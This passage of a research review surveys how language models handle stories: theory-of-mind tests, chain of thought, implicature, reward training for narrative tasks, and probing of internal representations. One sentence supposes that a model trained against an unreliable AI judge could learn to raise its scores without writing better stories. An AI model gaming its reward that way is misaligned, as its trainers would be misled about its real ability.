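|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5 | 73.4 | 71.1 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.6 | 63.5 | 64.1 | 65.2 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's outputs | 61.2 | 64.3 | 69.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.0 | 63.5 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.1 | 52.8 | 55.8 |

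In Yang and colleagues' results, including the earlier plot lowered the scores of every model with 14 billion parameters or fewer, by 3 to 7 points, and raised those of every larger model. The gain was under 2 points for the largest models and as much as 8 for those in between. A character's past can therefore help a model if the model is big enough to cope with the extra text. This contradicts the paper's statement that the earlier plot made the task harder for all models.

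The graph added about 2 to 5 points for most models when they had only the current plot, but nothing for Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4o could see the characters' private thoughts when it wrote both the questions and the graph, so the graph's statements may have included some of the answers. This makes it doubtful that the gain came from organizing the information better.

Another experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers trained three small models to write such statements themselves before answering, then tested them on five books that weren't in the training data. Accuracy was 2 to 4 points higher than after training on the answers alone. This suggests that spelling out what the characters think helps a little.

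### Short tests of theory of mind

Models struggle with novels but do better on the short stories that psychologists use to test children. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a toy on a bed and leaves the room, and Anne hides the toy under the bed. The child is asked where Sally will look first when she returns. Adults know that she will look on the bed, because she didn't see Anne move the toy. Children under about four and a half usually say she will look under it.

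In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could solve such problems and suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in them spontaneously. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman responded the same year by making small changes to the stories. In a standard version, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, among other changes, and the model he tested still answered that she believed the label. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a wider study in which GPT-4 remained about 10 points below people on every task. Yong and colleagues report that other researchers have found GPT-4 excellent at detecting false beliefs and indirect requests but weak at recognizing a faux pas.

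The dispute is partly about whether a correct answer comes from reasoning or from familiarity with a famous test. To test this, Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, wrote StorySim, a program that generates random stories about people moving between rooms. GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 both scored 100% on the Sally-Anne story. On random stories of the same length that also depended on a false belief, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%. Twelve students averaged 96% on stories from the program. Familiarity therefore seems to explain some, but far from all, of the models' success.

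Getachew and Saparov also asked models about the same event in two ways. Suppose Bob, Charlie and Alice meet, Bob leaves, and Alice later moves several times. One question is where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. The other describes the moment that determines the answer and asks where Alice went then. Every model did better on the second question. A 2026 revision of the study included GPT-5.4, which scored only 9 points higher than GPT-4 on the question about beliefs.

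The researchers conclude that tracking minds is harder for models than tracking events. But the question about events is also easier because it points to the moment that matters, while the question about beliefs requires the model to find that moment itself. GPT-4 also often answered that it didn't have enough information, and R1 often ran out of space while reconstructing a story of 100 events, which means many of the failures weren't mistaken answers about characters' beliefs.

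These questions mostly don't test whether a model understands characters' motives. The characters don't need to have goals, and to work out where Bob thinks Alice is, a model only needs to know who saw what, so the task resembles a logic problem. When Getachew and Saparov added questions about characters' goals, every model did worse on them than on any other kind of question.

### Knowing what a character thinks and predicting what they do

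A reader who understands a character's beliefs should be able to predict what that character will do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that small models often can't. One of their tests, SimpleToM, has three questions about each story. In a story of this kind, Ana picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour and walks to the till. The questions are whether she knows that the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or complain, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable.

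Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about what characters knew, but only 28.9% of those about what they would do and 26.2% of those about whether their behavior was reasonable. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%. On the questions about behavior, the model usually chose the wrong answer, as though characters would act on what the reader knows. Its overall score was 51.5%, which doesn't show how much its results differed between types of question.

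Saxena and colleagues consider that the model may be unable to infer an action from a belief, or may have this ability but fail to use it. Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behavior questions from 28.9% to 63.2%, which supports the second explanation. Adding brief training on an answered question from a related story raised it to 69.7%.

Yong and colleagues' results also suggest this. Their behavior questions state the character's motive, which serves as a reminder, and the same Llama model chose the correct answer from six options about 80% of the time. But the two tests differ in other ways. For example, a model predicting what Ana will do has to ignore something it knows but she doesn't, which isn't necessary for predicting Carter's decision about the job abroad.

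Unused ability doesn't explain everything. When Saxena and colleagues put an answered question from a related story into the prompt, Llama's accuracy on behavior rose to 66.0%, but its accuracy on whether the behavior was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. On a test that follows characters' mental states over time, such examples raised its score from 19.7% to only 32.6%. The gap also varied widely between tests. On the mental-state test, another small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, was better at reasoning about changes in mental states than at identifying them. Saxena and colleagues don't choose between the two explanations. The largest model they tested had 20 billion parameters, so the leading models may not have the same problem.

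## Does step-by-step reasoning help with stories as it does with mathematics?

Chain of thought made models much better at mathematics but has had mixed results on stories. It raised ChatGPT's score on film tropes but not GPT-4's. Reasoning training seemed to help DeepSeek's model choose the morals of fables, while extra reasoning made o3-mini worse at locating plot holes. Each of these tests covered one kind of story task, so they don't show whether stories or mathematics is the exception.

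### Where chain of thought helped in 2024

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) looked at a much wider range of tasks. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a model's scores with and without chain of thought. Across 1,218 comparisons, chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. The average score on all other tasks was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without it.

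They also ran 14 models themselves, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, on 20 sets of problems.

| Kind of problem | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic tasks and formal logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| "Soft" reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

Commonsense gained least, although it counts as factual reasoning in Su and colleagues' scheme. Mathematics is therefore more of an exception than stories are.

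The "soft" problems, which include reading passages from a law school admission test and MuSR's template-based murder mysteries, are the closest to stories. Their average gain was small, but results varied widely between models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained 8.1 points, while the small Qwen 2 7B lost 5.0. So the strongest models of 2024 already benefited somewhat from reasoning in steps about ordinary prose, though none of these problems asked for the theme of a published story.

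On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, as much as 95% of the gain from step-by-step reasoning came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. The sign doesn't cleanly separate mathematical questions from others, because a model may write one when it has chosen to calculate, but the result does show that the benefit went along with calculation.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues divided problems into planning and execution. In one problem, Courtney counts 48 people at an event and Kelly objects that this overstates the number by 20%. If Kelly is right, planning means turning the words into the equation 48 = 1.2 × n, and execution means solving it to get n = 40. The researchers had models write the plan as a computer program or a set of logical formulas. The models then answered directly from the plan, worked through it step by step, or had a separate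 program run it.

On many of the problem sets, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the improvement. Working through the plan in steps helped much more, and having a separate program run it usually worked best. Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain of thought mainly helps a model carry out symbolic steps and keep track of the results.

If step-by-step reasoning helps mainly with carrying out steps, it should help less with most stories, because they leave few steps to carry out. To identify a heroic sacrifice, for instance, a model must judge the character's motives from the plot, which is harder than applying the definition. The exceptions are consistent with this. Chain of thought helped moderately with MuSR's mysteries, which rest on a rule that the murderer has a motive, the means and an opportunity. Writing out a complete causal chain also let GPT-4o follow stories told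 in reverse.

This extension to stories is an inference, since the planning experiment used only mathematics and logic. It also concerns models prompted to think in steps. Sprague and colleagues left open whether models trained to reason would do better outside mathematics. Performance in the *Watson & Holmes* detective game improved greatly with reasoning models, which suggests that some do.

### Thinking about the structure of a chapter

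Many recent models let the user switch their thinking on or off, which allows a more direct comparison. *LitVISTA* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on chapters of English literary fiction averaging about 10,000 tokens. The researchers marked the events in advance, and the model had to give each event a role and link it to the event it depends on.

The three roles are the "impulse", which moves the plot to a new stage, the "resonance", which adds detail without advancing it, and the "pause", which holds the story still to intensify a moment. At the start of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Alice is tired of sitting on the bank, which is an impulse. Her sister's reading is a resonance, and Alice's thought about books without pictures is a pause. The next impulse, the White Rabbit running past, links back to Alice being tired and skips everything in between.

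The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for six of the ten models that the study lists both with and without thinking.

| Model | Roles, thinking off | Roles, thinking on | Links, thinking off | Links, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 30.3 | 24.1 | 4.6 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5 | 43.5 | 20.0 | 7.5 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.4 | 49.1 | 79.7 | 56.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29.5 | 26.5 | 50.8 | 16.4 |
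| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.5 | 30.8 | 29.1 | 26.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31.0 | 31.4 | 57.8 | 22.2 |

Thinking made GPT-5.1 far better at linking events and somewhat worse at judging their roles. It made Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 much worse at linking events. On a score that combines both tasks, five of the ten models improved with thinking and five declined.

Lu and colleagues suggest that thinking can make a model focus on narrow causal connections and neglect the story's overall organization. The results for the two GPT models fit this explanation, but Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite, improving on roles and declining on links. GPT-5.1's gain is also less impressive given that the older GPT-4o, which has no thinking mode, scored 73.3 on links. GPT-5.1's score without thinking was so low, at 4.6, that the model may have had trouble with the form of the task, such as keeping track of event numbers,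 which thinking then fixed.

The test set appears to contain only about ten chapters. Before the annotators settled their differences, their consistency was only 0.49 for roles, compared with 0.76 for links, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the openness of literary interpretation. A model can therefore lose points on roles for a defensible reading. The results show that thinking does not reliably help on this task, but they vary too much to establish that it hurts.

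### Reading "some" and "or" literally

Thinking could also change how a model interprets individual sentences. Someone who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, although the sentence is strictly true even if every boy plays. Linguists call this implied meaning an implicature. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (October 2026), Kou, Yang and colleagues asked models whether they would conclude from this sentence that the speaker believes not all boys play. "Yes" follows ordinary usage and "no" follows strict logic, so neither answer is simply an error.

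The researchers varied only how much each model thought. Qwen3-8B chose the ordinary reading of "some" 38.8% of the time without thinking and 1.1% with it. For "or", which people usually take to mean "not both", its rate fell by 37.7 points. The rate for the larger Qwen3-32B fell by more than 50 points for each word. Between minimal and high effort, GPT-5's rate fell by 20.6 points for "some" and 18.8 for "or".

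Of 40 open models, 30 became significantly more literal on at least one of the two words, and four became less literal. One exception was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose reading of "some" became 8.9 points less literal with thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also became less literal when it had to answer yes or no, but slightly more literal when it had three options.

Kou and colleagues then cut off Qwen3-8B's chain of thought at different points and made it answer immediately. It chose the ordinary, implied reading of "some" 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% after the full chain of thought. The model evidently tended to consider that reading early on and then reject it as it kept reasoning.

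By contrast, thinking helped when the meaning depended on context. For example, "I wore gloves" means "no" only as an answer to a question like "Did you leave fingerprints?" Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers and by 10.7 points on figurative language. On another set of indirect answers, the gain was 6.5 points, which was within the margin of error.

Understanding a story requires both kinds of inference. If a suspect tells the police that "some of us were home by midnight", a reader should wonder who wasn't. But the meaning of Anton the ferryman's remark about reading his son's letter at home depends on the rest of the story, which makes it more like the remark about gloves. Step-by-step reasoning might therefore help more with Anton's motives than it hurts with the suspect's "some". Kou and colleagues tested sentences and short exchanges, so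 we don't know whether this holds for whole stories.

### How a sum supplies its own reward

Reasoning models differ from earlier ones mainly in their training, so one proposed reason for their uneven progress is that some subjects are easier to train on. The relevant method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards based on an automatic check. For the pencil problem, it works like this:

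1. The training program selects a problem with a known answer, in this case 54.
2. The model makes several attempts, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. Suppose that four attempts end in 54, 54, 44 and 54.
3. The program compares each final answer with the known one and gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1.
4. It works out how each attempt did relative to the group. A common method subtracts the group's average reward (0.75) and divides by the standard deviation (0.43). Each correct attempt gets about +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73.
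5. It adjusts the model so that the text of attempts with positive scores becomes more likely, and the text of those with negative scores less likely.
6. It repeats the process with many other problems.

Nobody has to grade the reasoning. If checking a subtraction tends to lead to correct answers, training makes the model do it more often, even if nobody identified the habit as useful. But the model must get some of its four attempts right and some wrong. If all four earn the same reward, every score in step 4 is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

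Now suppose the problem is to give the point of the clockmaker story, and the answer key says "Love can outlast a quarrel." Four attempts might be "Love can outlast a quarrel", "Reconciliation can come too late", "Clocks need regular winding" and "People may show in deeds what they can't say." A program that looks for a match would score these 1, 0, 0 and 0. It would discourage two good interpretations as much as the remark about winding clocks. Adding more answers to the key would help, but no list could cover every good interpretation in every wording.

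A judge could score the answers instead, but people are slow and expensive, and an AI judge has to recognize a good answer itself. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard this is for a related task, choosing the better of two continuations of a story. Professional screenwriters labeled more than 4,000 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given each pair in both orders and matched the screenwriters' choice both times on only about 1,400. The researchers' own judge, trained on these and further examples, matched people's choices 68% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Rewards from such a judge would often be wrong, and a model could learn to get higher scores without writing better stories.

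### Is the lack of a reward the reason for the gap?

One hypothesis is that models lag on stories because stories offer no automatic reward. None of the studies here tests this directly, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is the whole explanation.

GPT-4 was already weak on film tropes in 2023, before developers made reasoning models, so training with verifiable rewards can't have created the gap between narrative and mathematical reasoning. It may have widened the gap by improving mathematical reasoning faster.

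Many questions about stories also have checkable answers. A claim in NoCha, the test on new novels, is either true or false, so a program could reward a model for judging it correctly. One difficulty is producing enough claims. A computer can generate endless sums for almost nothing, whereas according to Pham and colleagues, each NoCha claim cost about $1.70 and its writer first had to read the book. True-or-false questions are also a poor training signal because a random guess earns the reward half the time. A model is very unlikely to arrive at 54 pencils by luck, but GPT-4o often reached correct verdicts on NoCha for wrong reasons, and rewarding those verdicts would have reinforced the wrong reasons too.

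Kou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because they also tested models saved at different stages of training. Their prompts called for an answer without any thinking.

| Model | Training stage | Ordinary reading of "some", before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Reinforcement learning on mathematics only | 75.6 | 78.2 |
| OLMo 3 | Imitating examples of long reasoning | 75.6 | 39.7 |
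| OLMo 2 | Verifiable rewards | 37.2 | 24.4 |
| Tülu 3 | Learning from preferences between answers | 46.2 | 14.1 |
| Tülu 3 | Verifiable rewards | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first row doesn't show the large fall we would expect if rewards for correct sums made models read everything as logic. Training to imitate worked reasoning made OLMo 3 read literally, and preference training did the same to Tülu 3. Verifiable rewards had an effect in OLMo 2 but not in Tülu 3. These results count against the simple version of the hypothesis, that training with verifiable rewards spoils a model's sense of implied meaning. They are less relevant to the more modest version, that models just don't get the training in story skills that they get in mathematics.

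A better test would train one copy of a model further on mathematics and another copy the same amount on stories, then give both unfamiliar stories to interpret. The hypothesis would gain support if mathematical training left the scores on themes and motives unchanged while training on stories with a good reward raised them. It would lose support if training on mathematics alone helped just as much, or if models trained extensively on stories still couldn't interpret new ones.

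### Training models to understand stories

Pham and colleagues tried to solve the supply problem by having models write the questions. This seems circular, because no model at the time could reliably judge whether such claims about a book were true. When they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet whole books and asked it for true and false claims, only 27% of the claims in a sample were free of errors.

Their solution was to have models condense each of 479 out-of-copyright books into a summary and chapter outlines, and then have Claude write claims from the outlines, because building a claim from two known events is much easier than finding the events that settle a claim. This method raised the share of error-free claims to 83% and cost about five cents per claim. Each claim came with a chain of thought naming the relevant chapters.

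The team then used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to train small models on 16,000 of these claims. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers. Scores in the first two rows are for pairs of claims, so guessing would get 25%.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, before (%) | After (%) | Qwen2.5 7B, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New claims made by the same method | 27.9 | 76.0 | 51.0 | 73.9 |
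| NoCha | 16.5 | 32.2 | 24.1 | 32.4 |
| NarrativeQA, questions on books and film scripts | 47.7 | 49.0 | 40.3 | 46.0 |
| ∞Bench QA, questions on novels | 47.8 | 46.5 | 35.3 | 42.3 |
| MuSR, mysteries and other puzzles | 40.3 | 43.6 | 41.2 | 45.2 |

These are gains in understanding, but most of the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Llama gained 48 points on claims produced by the same method but only 16 on claims written by human readers, where it still scored only slightly above chance. Pham and colleagues suggest that human readers ask about small details that an outline omits. Training on claims about single chapters worked slightly better than training on claims that connect several chapters, even on tests about several chapters. The researchers think models this small may not be able to learn much from the harder examples.

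*ClueWeaver* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward the search for evidence, which avoided having to judge interpretations. Its system has two parts, both based on the small model Qwen3-4B. A Finder reads a long story in segments and keeps those that contain clues. An Interpreter then answers the question from those segments, citing paragraph numbers.

People had marked the relevant paragraphs, so a program could calculate the rewards. The Finder received 1.5 points for keeping a segment with evidence, up to 1.5 more for citing the right paragraphs, and 1.25 for rejecting a segment without evidence. The Interpreter received most of its reward for the right answer, and could get credit for a good explanation only if the answer was correct. It also received more for answering a multiple-choice question correctly than a true-or-false one, because guessing is less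 likely to succeed.

On questions about detective novels, Qwen3-4B scored 36.5% by itself, when it could read only the first part of a long book, and 55.8% as part of the full system. Most of that gain came without reinforcement learning, since the same system scored 50.0% without it, 13.5 points better than the model alone. Reinforcement learning added the other 5.8 points, or about six questions.

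Nearly all the benefit came from training the Finder. Leaving out that training lowered the score by 6.8 points, compared with 1.0 for the Interpreter. This may be because rewards help most when success can be defined exactly, as it can for finding the right paragraph, or because the Interpreter had less to learn. The training examples came from the same collections as the test questions, so the study doesn't show that the skill would transfer to other kinds of story question.

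### Training models to write stories

Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to improve the stories that models write. This is a different goal, because a model can learn to write a well-formed plot without getting better at interpreting someone else's.

In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) use the text of a novel to reward a model's reasoning. The model reads a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the plot so far, notes on the main characters, the latest chapter and a brief synopsis of the next one. It reasons about these and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. The reward depends on whether the plan makes the author's real chapter easier for a second model to predict.

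The measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token. A lower figure means better prediction. The reward depends on the percentage improvement:

Improvement = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without the plan)

A plan that lowers perplexity from 20 to 19.6 improves it by 2%, which earns the full reward of 1. An improvement of 1% to 2% earns 0.9, one of 0.05% to 1% earns 0.5, and anything smaller earns nothing. No one has to judge whether the plan is good, but the method assumes that a plan leading toward the author's chapter is better than one leading elsewhere.

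Gurung and Lapata trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 22 recent novels and tested it on four others. People who work in creative writing compared the resulting chapters. Their choices gave an estimated 76.5% chance that a reader would prefer a chapter from the trained system to one written without a plan, and a 64.7% chance that they would prefer it to one that used an untrained model's plan. Each estimate is based on 20 comparisons. The gains were largest in creativity and overall preference. Characters showed no sign of improvement, with a 46.7% chance that a reader would prefer the trained system's chapter to one written without a plan. Readers almost always preferred the human author's chapter to any model's version.

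The researchers showed that the trained model writes better, but they didn't test whether it also answers questions about a novel better. Predicting a chapter seems to require some understanding of what the characters want.

In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) based their reward on literary theory. The structuralist critic Tzvetan Todorov described a plot as a sequence of five stages: a stable situation, a disruption, recognition of the disruption, an attempt to repair it, and a new stability. The researchers gave small models a five-sentence story with one event changed and asked for a new ending. An AI judge then rewarded endings that contained more of Todorov's stages.

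In one story, Kimmy is on a trip to Paris, and the plot is changed so that her plane crashes and kills everyone on board. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate human endings wrote that the passengers couldn't wait to see the museums and that Kimmy was very excited. The version trained with rewards described searchers finding the wreckage on the ocean floor.

A different AI judge rated the finished stories from 1 to 3 on logic, completeness and how well the events connected. Liu and colleagues used the lowest of the three ratings as the overall score. Llama's average score rose from 2.08 to 2.55 with reward training, compared with 2.26 for imitation training and 2.81 for human writers. In a blind comparison, a reader preferred the reward-trained version to the imitation-trained one 72% of the time, but the only reader was one of the paper's authors.

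The study also shows that annotators can disagree sharply even about a story of a few sentences, leaving little agreement for a reward to capture. In one story, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, discovers that he forgot his money, and looks around for something else he can afford. One annotator called this logically impossible, since a man with no money can't afford anything. Another gave it full marks, reasoning that Evan had left behind only the large sum for the bicycle and still had his usual cash.

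## Do models represent more of a story than they report?

Saxena and colleagues found that reminding a small Llama model what a character knew more than doubled its accuracy at predicting what the character would do. A wrong answer about a story can therefore have two causes. The model may never have formed the representation it needed, such as a link between the letters that Anton the ferryman left sealed and his remark about reading at home, or it may have formed it but not used it in its answer. The first problem calls for a model that reads better, but a different question or a little more training might fix the second.

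### How researchers look inside a model

Researchers can record and change every number inside an open model. As Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*, a model splits its input into tokens and, in each of several dozen layers, computes an internal state for every token, which is a long list of numbers. A mechanism called attention lets each state draw on the states of earlier tokens but not later ones. The model computes its answer from the state at the last token.

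A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these states as input. To build one that detects contradictions, a researcher records a model's states for stories labeled as coherent or contradictory and finds the weights that best separate the two groups. The probe multiplies each number in a state by its weight, then adds up the results and a constant. If the total is above zero, it labels the story contradictory. For example, if a state had only the two numbers 0.9 and 0.4, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, the total would be 1.8 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.4, so the label would be "contradictory". If the probe also works on new stories, the states must contain information that correlates with contradictions.

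A model can represent information without using it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers remove part of the model's computation, usually by setting it to zero, and see which tasks the model then does worse on. This is called ablation. They compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of parts at random, because almost any damage makes a model somewhat worse.

### Stories that contradict themselves

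*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) compares models' internal states with their answers, using 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from a psychology experiment on reading. The two stories in a pair differ in only one passage. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both stories, but only one story has an earlier passage that conflicts with this by establishing that she is a vegetarian. The sentence about the order is the same in both, so a probe can't succeed just by recognizing its words.

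The researchers probed six open models at the end of the critical sentence and again at the end of the story. They also asked the models how coherent each story was, using 30 versions of the prompt. Guessing would score 50% on each measure.

| Model | Probe at the critical sentence (%) | Probe at the end of the story (%) | Model's own answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
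| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8 | 81.7 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0 | 66.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0 | 68.3 | 72.0 |
| Llama 8B, trained on R1's outputs | 85.0 | 60.0 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 84.2 | 62.5 | 73.7 |

Every model's answers were less accurate than the probe at the critical sentence, by 8 to 33 points. On a seven-point coherence scale, Qwen2.5 7B rated coherent stories 6.63 on average and contradictory ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B separated them best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61. De Langis and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought no substantial improvement. That holds for the Llama model trained on R1's outputs, but Qwen3-8B's averages, 6.17 and 5.00, were much further apart than the older Qwen2.5 7B's. Qwen3-8B also sometimes objected to harmless details, such as a man doing extra exercise before and after his walks.

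The case for hidden knowledge is weaker at the end of the story, where the probes' accuracy dropped and two of the models answered more accurately than the probes did. The models may have lost information about the contradiction as they processed the rest of the story, or the information may have stayed at the earlier token, where attention could still reach it when the model answered.

The comparison also favors the probe, which was trained on labeled examples and applied to the right sentence. The models had to find the contradiction themselves, without examples. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026), a study of which words speakers stress, similarly cautions that probes and prompts use labeled data in different ways. De Langis and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may have detected surprise rather than incoherence. A vegetarian ordering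 a cheeseburger is unexpected as well as incoherent, and none of the stories had a surprising event that made sense, such as a good plot twist.

A larger test found contradictions harder to detect. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 examples of short stories whose last sentence either fit or contradicted what came before, as when a bald character goes for a haircut. Probes reached an F1 of 0.70 on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, and 0.84 on the larger Gemma-2-27B. If half the endings were contradictory, a program that called every ending contradictory would score 0.67, so 0.70 would be barely better than no detection. On news summaries with invented details, a probe of the 9B model scored 0.98.

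### The same gap on logic problems

Models can also fail to report what they represent on tasks that don't involve a story. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Yet a probe given one valid and one invalid conclusion would rank the valid one higher about 96% of the time.

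Most of this information had reached the model's output. Before answering, a model scores both "yes" and "no", and the difference between the scores ranked 89% of such pairs correctly. But "yes" always had the higher score, even for invalid conclusions. When the researchers required "yes" to lead by a larger margin before counting it as the answer, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. In the 8B version of the model, the probe was less than one percentage point better than the output scores.

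Some of the generous coherence ratings may come from a similar bias toward approval. If so, researchers could correct them by adjusting how they read the answers, without improving the models' understanding of stories. Later training can also widen or narrow the gap between what models represent and what they report. Laubrock found that it corrected several models' answers about whether negated statements were true, even though probes could already read this information almost perfectly. On average, it made models worse at saying whether a person or an AI had written a text.

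### Conflicts of character and setting

In 15 of the 25 story pairs, a character violates an established trait, as Mary does. In the other 10, an event doesn't suit the setting, as when Tim puts on old faded jeans for a formal restaurant. The probes generally detected the setting conflicts better. de Langis and colleagues suggest that models learned in training how people dress for a formal restaurant, whereas Mary's diet appears only in her story. Karpinska and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the low scores on fantasy novels.

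The researchers also point out that setting conflicts raised the perplexity of the critical sentence more than trait conflicts did. But the sentences about settings were harder to predict even in the coherent stories. In the 18 original pairs, Llama 3.1 70B's perplexity roughly doubled in both cases, from 6.3 to 11.7 for traits and from 16.0 to 31.3 for settings. Across the six models, both kinds of conflict multiplied perplexity by between 1.5 and 2.2. The perplexity results therefore add little to the probe results, which came from only 10 pairs of one kind and 15 of the other.

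People spent about the same time on the critical sentence in both kinds of story, 1.97 seconds for settings and 1.91 for traits. This doesn't show that people notice both kinds of contradiction equally well, because the comparison doesn't isolate how much a contradiction slowed them down. The researchers had too little data to test that.

### Analogies between stories

Recognizing that two stories make the same point requires more abstraction than noticing a contradiction. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig et al., 2026) tests this ability with the proverb stories from ARN. In one of the hardest examples, a new chief executive pursues a startup that turns out to be a costly mistake. The matching story is about someone who keeps burning the turkey. Both illustrate the proverb "hindsight is twenty-twenty". The wrong answer is tempting because it is also about a new chief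 executive.

The task was to rank stories that shared a proverb above those that didn't. The researchers set a similar task using phrases from Saint Augustine's Latin sermons, where the correct matches had parallel wording, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened". Scores are mean average precision, with a maximum of 1.

| Task | Llama 1B, probe | Llama 1B, prompted | GPT-5.2, prompted | Claude Opus 4.5, prompted |
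|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories with the same point | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Phrases with parallel wording | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The paper's title fits only the second row, and even there the gap is doubtful. Parallel phrases are usually close together in a sermon, so a program that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, better than the probe. The prompts listed the phrases in random order, which removed this clue. The probe may have done well mainly because the internal states contain information about position.

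For stories, Llama showed no sign of representing analogies that it failed to report. When prompted, it ranked a right story above a wrong one 49% of the time, no better than guessing, and the 8B version did so 45% of the time. A low probe score doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a model could store it in a form that a simple probe can't extract. But the result fits better with the possibility that small models don't form the representation at all than with the possibility that they form it and don't report it.

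GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked such pairs correctly 89% of the time. Outside researchers can't probe these models to find out how, because their developers don't release the weights.

### Components that respond to stories

*Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used ablation to test whether models depend on the parts that respond to stories. The models were GPT-2 Small, from 2019, and Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024.

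1. They took 13,530 passages from 18 genres, including fables, novels and legal texts. Language models rated how far each passage had a central character, a clear sequence of events and a world that a reader can imagine. The average of the three ratings measured how story-like the passage was.
2. They ran the passages through each model and recorded how strongly its components responded.
3. They selected the components whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.5 with the ratings.
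4. They removed these components and compared the effects with those of random removal.

The components included attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and individual neurons. The most important were features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons. The researchers selected 2,529 features in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama, less than 1% of the total in each.

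On 394 separate passages that people had rated for how story-like they were, removing the features made the next token harder to predict, especially in the more story-like passages. The increase in difficulty correlated with the rating at 0.83 to 0.86 in the three models, and at close to zero for random removal. The features also affected writing. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about a rider who swerves and hits a pothole. Without the features most closely tied to characters, it wrote repair instructions instead.

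The researchers then gave Gemma and Llama standard tests, leaving out GPT-2 because it scored near chance. In story completion, the model chooses between two endings to a four-sentence story. The narrative questions are about causes and effects in personal blog posts, and the science questions come with a relevant fact.

| Model | Test | Score before removal (%) | Change without story features (points) | Change without random features (points) |
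|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Story completion, English | 82.7 | −11.6 | −2.6 |
| Gemma | Narrative questions | 42.6 | −6.2 | −3.4 |
| Gemma | Science questions | 69.4 | −0.5 | −3.1 |
| Llama | Story completion, English | 85.0 | −7.1 | −0.7 |
| Llama | Narrative questions | 81.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Llama | Science questions | 86.9 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Removing the story features hurt performance on both narrative tests more than removing random features did, without comparable harm on the science questions. The random features matched the story features only in number, so the story features could simply have mattered more for tasks in general, but the science results make that unlikely.

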